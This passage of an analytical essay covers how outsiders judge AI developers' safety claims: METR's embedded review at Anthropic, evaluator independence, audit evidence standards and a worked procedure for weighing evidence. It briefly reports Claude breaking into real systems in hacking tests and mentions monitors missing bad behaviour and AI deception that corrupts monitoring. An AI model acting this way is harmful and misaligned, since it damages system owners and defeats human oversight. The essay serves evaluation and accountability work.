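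METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic stated that this model had probably not met it. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. METR's review may not have prompted the change, because Anthropic had already warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

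### Eleven weeks inside, with most of the evidence redacted

METR's findings on the actual pace came from its longest stay, between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers. This was more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees, which outsiders can't tell from launches alone.

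Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures behind this:

| Measurement | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
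| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A researcher can finish the coding in an hour and still wait days for a training run, so that figure is compatible with a doubling overall. This gap is also a reason not to judge a company's progress by how productive its staff feel.

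Readers can't check most of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

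The reason is credible for this subject, because a rival would want to copy whatever speeds up research, and helping every company go faster could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so a careless company would have made them too. They are less suspicious than a gap in a system card because METR has seen the missing evidence and could tell readers where its conclusions depended on it. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but conceded that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

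Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's assessment had led many people to expect very advanced AI sooner. He thought a naive extrapolation put full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, less than a year away. METR itself wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

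### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that METR could not be a meaningful check, citing its people, money and powers.

METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

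The argument about money is less direct. The tokens METR accepts can be worth a great deal. METR also grew out of an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but points to $10 million that METR recently received from a RAND programme Coefficient had funded. He suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits he can't prove it.

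His last objection is that Anthropic can simply withdraw METR's access. A bank can't dismiss its regulator.

Anthropic published its terms a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave up its veto. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

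These terms answer part of the criticism. A company that can't veto a report has less power over the people who write it, and unreasonable redactions are embarrassing because METR is free to criticise them. METR had also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which should help it hire. But the terms don't affect personal friendships, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement. The narrower categories may not produce fuller reports on research speed either, because assessing it depends on compute and training information, and Anthropic gives both as examples of what it can't publish.

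Readers can use METR's work without settling whether it is independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent evaluator would agree with a company's claim of low risk 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Agreement would then raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 75%. A captured evaluator would agree every time, whether or not the claim were true. If a reader thinks METR is as likely to be captured as independent, the chance of agreement is 95% if the claim is true and 65% if it is false, so agreement raises the reader's confidence from 50% to only 59%.

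Disagreement still counts fully as evidence, because in this example only an independent evaluator ever disagrees. Gyges's argument is therefore a good reason to discount METR's agreement that Anthropic's risks were low, but not its findings that the survey was miscounted, that the monitoring looked weak or that the models might have crossed the threshold in July.

### Publishing the evidence behind a conclusion

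Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. The evaluator's independence would then matter less, because outside scientists could make the difficult judgements themselves, though they would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying.

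Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is legally and socially awkward to arrange in private. Scientists with no stake in any AI company could join the debate over safety standards. And outsiders could tell competent evaluators from friendly ones, which would make it harder for companies to get away with choosing a friendly one.

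She also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. In her view, evaluators should spend more time producing new evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

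Cotra concedes that trade secrets and limited staff time make full transparency impossible. The METR assessment published six weeks after her essay fell well short of full transparency. Her first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, since both depend on rivals learning from what an evaluator publishes. The conflict is smaller for some subjects. For example, evidence on how often a monitor misses bad behaviour would help other companies build better monitors but would hardly speed up their training. Evaluators could therefore push hardest to publish that kind of evidence, and accept more redaction of how a company improves its models.

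### What inside access cannot fix

An evaluator can examine only records that exist and that the company can find. For example, METR could not have read the suspicious chats on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because for eleven months they were not sent for review. An evaluator also can't see the result of a test the company decided not to run.

Even a company that wants to cooperate may not know what relevant records it has. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, it noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The outside request led to a discovery before METR had written anything, a benefit that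 no review of METR's reports would reveal. An evaluator who had accepted the first set of transcripts would have worked from an incomplete one.

The company also influences whom evaluators talk to. METR held about fifteen interviews in eleven weeks at Anthropic, which has thousands of employees and could decline METR's requests. Anthropic now encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Employees who fear for their jobs may still keep quiet, particularly if they know the evaluators have friends in management. Evaluators could reduce this problem by choosing some interviewees at random from a full staff list and reporting how many refused.

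Companies also have a legitimate reason to limit access, because every evaluator who holds a secret is another person it could be stolen from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Finally, a review can arrive too late to influence the decisions it covers. METR's judgement that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold became public on 5 November, almost four months after the date it described. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made about as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in eight months.

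## Combining the evidence into a judgement

Anyone who judges an AI developer will eventually find conflicting evidence, such as a reassuring system card and an incident that an outsider discovered. Financial auditors routinely face this problem, and their professional standards include rules for ranking evidence. Most of these rules also work for judging AI developers.

### How financial auditors rank evidence

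The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for auditors around the world. Its standard on evidence is ISA 500, and New Zealand's External Reporting Board publishes a conforming version, XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026). The American equivalent is PCAOB's *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The rankings in the two standards are nearly the same:

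- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it.
- A company's own records are more reliable if it has effective controls over how staff produce them.
- What auditors see for themselves is more reliable than what they infer or hear from others.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies.

ISA 500 also ranks written evidence above oral evidence, so minutes taken during a meeting are better than someone's later spoken account of it. XRB warns that all these rules have exceptions. For example, an independent source may know too little about the subject. A journalist is more independent than a developer's engineer but may not understand why a test failed.

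Auditors can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. Five blog posts by a company about its own safeguards are little better as evidence than one. Under AS 1105, auditors also can't conclude that a control works just because employees told them so. Intentions are harder to document, so ISA 500 suggests looking at whether managers have carried out their stated intentions before. Similarly, a developer's record of keeping promises helps readers judge how much weight to give a new one.

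Both standards also forbid auditors to generalise from items they picked for a particular reason. If an auditor examines the ten largest payments, the result covers only those ten. The same applies to transcripts a developer found with a keyword search.

Checking a developer's incident reports can show whether they are accurate, but not whether any are missing. To find missing ones, an investigator would have to start with server logs, customer complaints or victims, and then check whether each incident has a report. Similarly, an auditor can start with a company's accounts to check whether it has overstated its debts, but has to start with other records, such as suppliers' statements or unpaid invoices, to find debts it has left out.

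When two pieces of evidence conflict, auditors have to investigate until they resolve it, rather than just pick the piece they trust more. They then have to consider what the conflict implies for the rest of the audit. If server logs show that a developer gave the wrong date for one incident, auditors need to check the other dates in its account too.

An outsider often can't follow this last rule, because the extra work requires records that the developer controls. Financial auditors can refuse to give a clean opinion if a company won't provide its records, and they can judge those records against agreed accounting rules. People who judge AI developers have neither advantage. If they can't resolve a conflict, they should report it as unresolved.

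The IAASB is revising ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence, and comments on the draft are due by 15 December 2026 (IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026)). Auditors would have to evaluate how reliable information is, whereas they now only have to consider it. The qualities to look for would include completeness and absence of bias, according to an Australian summary, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Under the board's revised fraud standard, auditors should also avoid favouring either evidence that supports management or evidence that contradicts it (IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025)). Critics of AI companies could usefully apply the same rule to evidence for and against a company's claims.

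### Proposals for auditing AI developers

The most detailed proposal for AI is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), from AVERI, an organisation that promotes the auditing of frontier AI companies. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, and an auditor has to take less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
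|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
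| 3 | Years; all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

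In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the best of current practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for detecting selective disclosure. At level 2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and read records of its decisions, so they can check whether it published only its best results. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack took six days, less than even a level 1 audit. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came closer to level 2, though METR did not use the unreleased models. Cost is a poor excuse for a large developer to stop at level 1, because $1 million is a tiny share of its revenue.

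If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. This is sound if careless companies refuse more often than careful ones, but a company may have other reasons to refuse. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. A refusal like this should count less against a company that lets another outside evaluator run similar tests.

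Other proposals differ mainly in who picks the auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess the largest developers, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before launch, an idea that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, modelled on Wall Street's self-regulator (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Such a body could recruit experts quickly, but the companies it judged would probably help set its tests. Licensing makes it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor, if the licensing authority is independent.

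### A procedure for weighing the evidence

An outsider without an auditor's powers can still weigh evidence in an orderly way.

1. **State the claim.** "The developer is careful" will do as a summary. A narrower claim, such as "it found and reported the serious hacking risks in the models it launched this year", is easier to test.
2. **Fix in advance what would count for and against it.** Write down which documents, dates and incidents to collect before looking at any of them. Otherwise it is tempting to stop searching once the list supports the expected answer.
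3. **Write down the selection rule behind each item.** Ask who decided that outsiders would see it, and whether they would have seen the opposite result. Ask the same about the evaluator's own choices, such as why this incident is on the list and another isn't.
4. **Estimate a range for each likelihood ratio.** It helps to imagine 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones in the same circumstances, and to guess how many of each would produce the item.
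5. **Group items that have a common cause.** Start with the strongest item in the group, then ask how much the others add for someone who already knows about it.
6. **Seek the developer's explanation.** Change an estimate if the explanation is checkable and turns out to be right. If a careless developer could have given the same explanation, leave the estimate alone.
7. **Report how far the verdict depends on the weakest estimates.** Name the estimate that would change the answer and the value at which it would do so.

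The numbers in the example below are invented. The developer published its safety report a few days after a limited preview of the model, which careful developers sometimes do too.

| Item | Selection rule | Ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable system card | The developer chose the results | 1.1 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Late safety report | The evaluator checked every launch that year | 0.7 | 0.5–0.9 |
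| Incident found by an outsider | The developer had no say in whether it came out | 0.4 | 0.2–0.7 |
| Clean review of internal records | The evaluator drew the sample at random | 3 | 1.5–6 |

If the four items are independent, the ratios multiply to 0.92. Starting from even odds, this gives a 48% chance that the developer is careful, so the verdict is slightly unfavourable.

Now suppose the evaluator learns that the late report and the incident both happened because the developer had moved half of its safety team to another project. Counting both would penalise the developer twice for the same decision. If the late report adds nothing once the incident is known, the evaluator counts the pair once, at 0.4. The product rises to 1.32 and the chance to 57%, which reverses the verdict even though the facts about the report and the incident haven't changed.

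The late report may still add some evidence, but it would change the verdict back only if its ratio, for someone who already knew about the incident, were below about 0.76 (1/1.32). Evaluators should group favourable items just as strictly. For example, a system card and a reassuring interview with the person who wrote it are nearly one item.

The review is the most valuable item because the evaluator chose the sample. Suppose careful developers skip a required check in 1% of their release decisions and careless ones in 5%. A random sample of 25 decisions would contain no skipped checks 78% of the time for a careful developer and 28% of the time for a careless one, a ratio of 2.8. With 50 decisions, the ratio would be 7.9. But if the developer had picked the 25 decisions, either kind could probably have found 25 without a skipped check, and the ratio would be about 1. The example's total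 would drop from 1.32 to 0.44, or a 31% chance that the developer is careful.

For the last step, the evaluator can move one estimate at a time to each end of its range, with the late report and the incident still grouped:

| Estimate moved | Chance that the developer is careful, low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| System card | 55% | 61% |
| Incident and late report | 40% | 70% |
| Review of records | 40% | 73% |

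Rereading the system card wouldn't help the evaluator, since no plausible value for it changes the answer. The incident and the review can each change it. For example, if the developer could prove from its logs that it noticed the incident before the outsider did, the evaluator might raise the incident's ratio from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance that the developer is careful would rise to 73%. That chance ranges from 23% with every estimate at its worst to 85% with every estimate at its best. The evidence leans slightly towards a careful developer, but better information about the incident could easily reverse this.

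### Which proxies to track

The table ranks the proxies for launches, resources and incidents by the five criteria for a good proxy. The order is a judgement that gives the most weight to separation and difficulty of faking, because wide coverage is useless if careless developers can easily score as well as careful ones.

| Proxy | Separation | Cost of faking | Innocent explanations | Coverage | Time until gaming |
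|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who noticed an incident first | Good | High | Victims naturally see some attacks first | Developers with public incidents | Long |
| 2. Items missing from a required report | Good if the requirement is clear | Moderate, since a vague answer may pass | Ambiguous wording | All large developers | Medium, until the next framework promises less |
| 3. Days to notice an incident, then to disclose it | Good | High for noticing, moderate for disclosing | Some failures are subtle | Incidents with published dates | Medium |
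| 4. Days that outside testers had with the final model | Fairly good | Moderate | Testers may know a nearly identical model | Developers that publish the dates | Short |
| 5. Departures of safety researchers relative to other researchers | Modest | High | Rivals hire from good teams; small numbers | Developers whose researchers publish | Long |
| 6. Corrections that outsiders forced | Modest | Moderate | Early accounts are often incomplete | Developers with public incidents | Medium |
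| 7. Safety's share of research compute | Modest | Low without an auditor | Cheaper methods; one large training run | Very few developers | Short |
| 8. Days between launch and safety report | Low if on time, good if late | Low, since a thin report meets the deadline | Slow drafting | All large developers | Short |

The first proxy is hard to manipulate but covers only developers with public incidents. The second covers every large developer, so using both leaves fewer gaps than using either alone. The share of compute used for safety would rank much higher if auditors verified it. The last proxy is still worth recording because it takes almost no effort to check.

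### False alarms and missed dangers

A 50% chance that a developer is careful has no special importance. What someone should do depends on how bad it would be to accuse a careful developer (a false alarm) and how bad it would be to trust a careless one (a missed danger). It makes sense to act when

chance that the developer is careless > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed danger. Reasonable people will disagree about these costs, but rough guesses already separate the decisions:

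| Decision | *F* : *M* | Act if the chance of carelessness is above |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator asks for records | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| An evaluator declines to endorse a safety claim | 1 : 3 | 25% |
| A researcher publishes an accusation | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| A regulator seeks a large penalty | 9 : 1 | 90% |

In the worked example, grouping lowered the chance of carelessness from 52% to 43%. This reversed the verdict but changed none of the decisions in the table. Either figure is a good reason to ask for records, but not to seek a penalty. The threshold would be much lower for an order to stop using a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, because a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm.

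Regulators can act early because their first steps take little effort and they can demand records. They should choose which records to see at random. If a developer skipped a required check in 5% of cases, a random sample of 59 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those cases. If it skipped the check in 1% of cases, the regulator would need 299 records for the same chance. The sample can't include records missing from the list it is drawn from, so the regulator should first compare that list with something the developer didn't write, such as a cloud provider's bills.

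Regulators can be under pressure too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had recently asked officials at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report to it informally. If political leaders want a launch to go ahead, a favourable government test deserves some of the scepticism given to a company's own favourable test.

Evaluators depend on AI developers for access, so they have to bargain with them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly supported editorial independence in September. The companies worried that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Possible safeguards included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators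 from working at two companies at once. The worry is reasonable, but employees may not speak freely with a colleague watching, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't compare it with others.

Some kinds of access can substitute for others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks, and varied how much access the networks had to the audited model's internals, how many queries they could make and how much compute they had.

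- To measure how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra queries and capacity helped more than seeing inside it.
- To detect whether a developer had secretly swapped in the model's answer to a different question, seeing inside was decisive.
- To catch lies by four large language models, the first step inside the model was crucial, and extra queries and capacity helped modestly.

The first two tasks used small models that the researchers had built, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a frontier model. Still, the results suggest that an evaluator who wants to measure an average could accept more queries in place of internal access, but that one who suspects the developer of tampering with the evidence should not.

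The most important terms for evaluators to negotiate are the right to choose the sample and the right to say publicly what the company refused. Evaluators would also get better terms by negotiating together, because a company can otherwise pick whoever asks for least. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that a September letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies. An evaluator can lose its access over a false alarm, while a missed danger may never be traced back to it, so readers should allow for some leniency in its findings.

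**Researchers** have no special access, but nobody can revoke the access they do have. They can save system cards and frameworks on the day of publication, preferably in a public archive so that the developer can't dispute the copies. They can also choose one measure in advance and apply it to every developer. A researcher who instead tries ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of making a careful developer look bad, has a 40% chance of finding at least one that does.

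However, if a researcher announces the measure in advance, developers know what to game. The researcher can avoid this by studying launches that have already happened. For future launches, they can publish only a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that doesn't reveal the plan but can later be used to prove that it existed when the hash was published.

### Whether penalties teach developers to hide bad news

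Developers can choose whether to disclose much of their bad news, so an outsider who punishes them for what they disclose may hear less of it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote in Fortune that the public knew about the summer's AI hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This fairly describes the incidents Anthropic found by searching its own transcripts, but it overlooks Hugging Face, which was the first to announce the attack on its systems.

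The size of the problem depends on how outsiders treat a fault that a developer hid. Let *D* be what a developer loses by disclosing a fault, *H* what it loses if outsiders discover that it hid the fault, and *p* the probability that they do. A developer that cares only about its reputation will disclose the fault if

*D* < *pH*

If outsiders react as badly to a fault the developer admits as to a hidden one they discover, the developer does better by hiding faults unless discovery is certain. With a 20% chance of discovery, the reaction to a hidden fault must be more than five times as bad to make admitting it the better choice. If random inspections and protection for whistleblowers raise that chance to 50%, the reaction only has to be more than twice as bad.

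Outsiders should therefore penalise concealment more than faults. A hidden fault is stronger evidence of carelessness than an admitted one, so this requires no special leniency towards developers who admit faults. Admitted faults should still carry some penalty, or developers would have less reason to prevent them.

Developers can also avoid creating unflattering records. If evaluators treat every message that raises a concern in a company's files as a scandal, managers will tell staff not to write them. An evaluator can discourage this by treating a missing record as worse than an unflattering one, at least where the developer had promised to keep it. ISA 500 gives this approach some support, since it counts missing information, such as a manager's refusal to confirm something in writing, as evidence.

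### Whether the numbers are too precise

Nobody has measured how often careless developers publish late safety reports, so a ratio of 0.7 is a guess. Multiplying guesses can make them look like a measurement, and small errors compound. If an evaluator gives ten worthless items a ratio of 1.3 each, the product is 13.8, which turns even odds into a 93% chance that the developer is careful. The auditors' rule that quantity can't make up for quality helps prevent this. An evaluator who can't explain why an item's ratio differs from 1 should leave the item out.

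Reporting ranges also helps, as does giving the value at which the verdict would change. "The developer is probably careful if the review deserves a ratio above 2.3" is more useful than "57%", because a reader can dispute whether the review deserves that ratio. Evaluators should also keep the combined ratio separate from their starting odds. With a ratio of 1.32, a reader who began at 20% ends at 25%, and one who began at 80% ends at 84%, so they can agree that this evidence was weak even though they still disagree about the developer.

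An evaluator who avoids numbers still has to guess. Someone who writes that an incident "raises serious concerns" has judged how often careful developers have such incidents, but readers can't see or correct that judgement. An evaluator who dislikes ratios can still follow the other steps and describe each item as weak or strong evidence. Most of the errors in the worked example, such as counting one cause twice or trusting records that the developer picked, would be just as serious in an evaluation without numbers.
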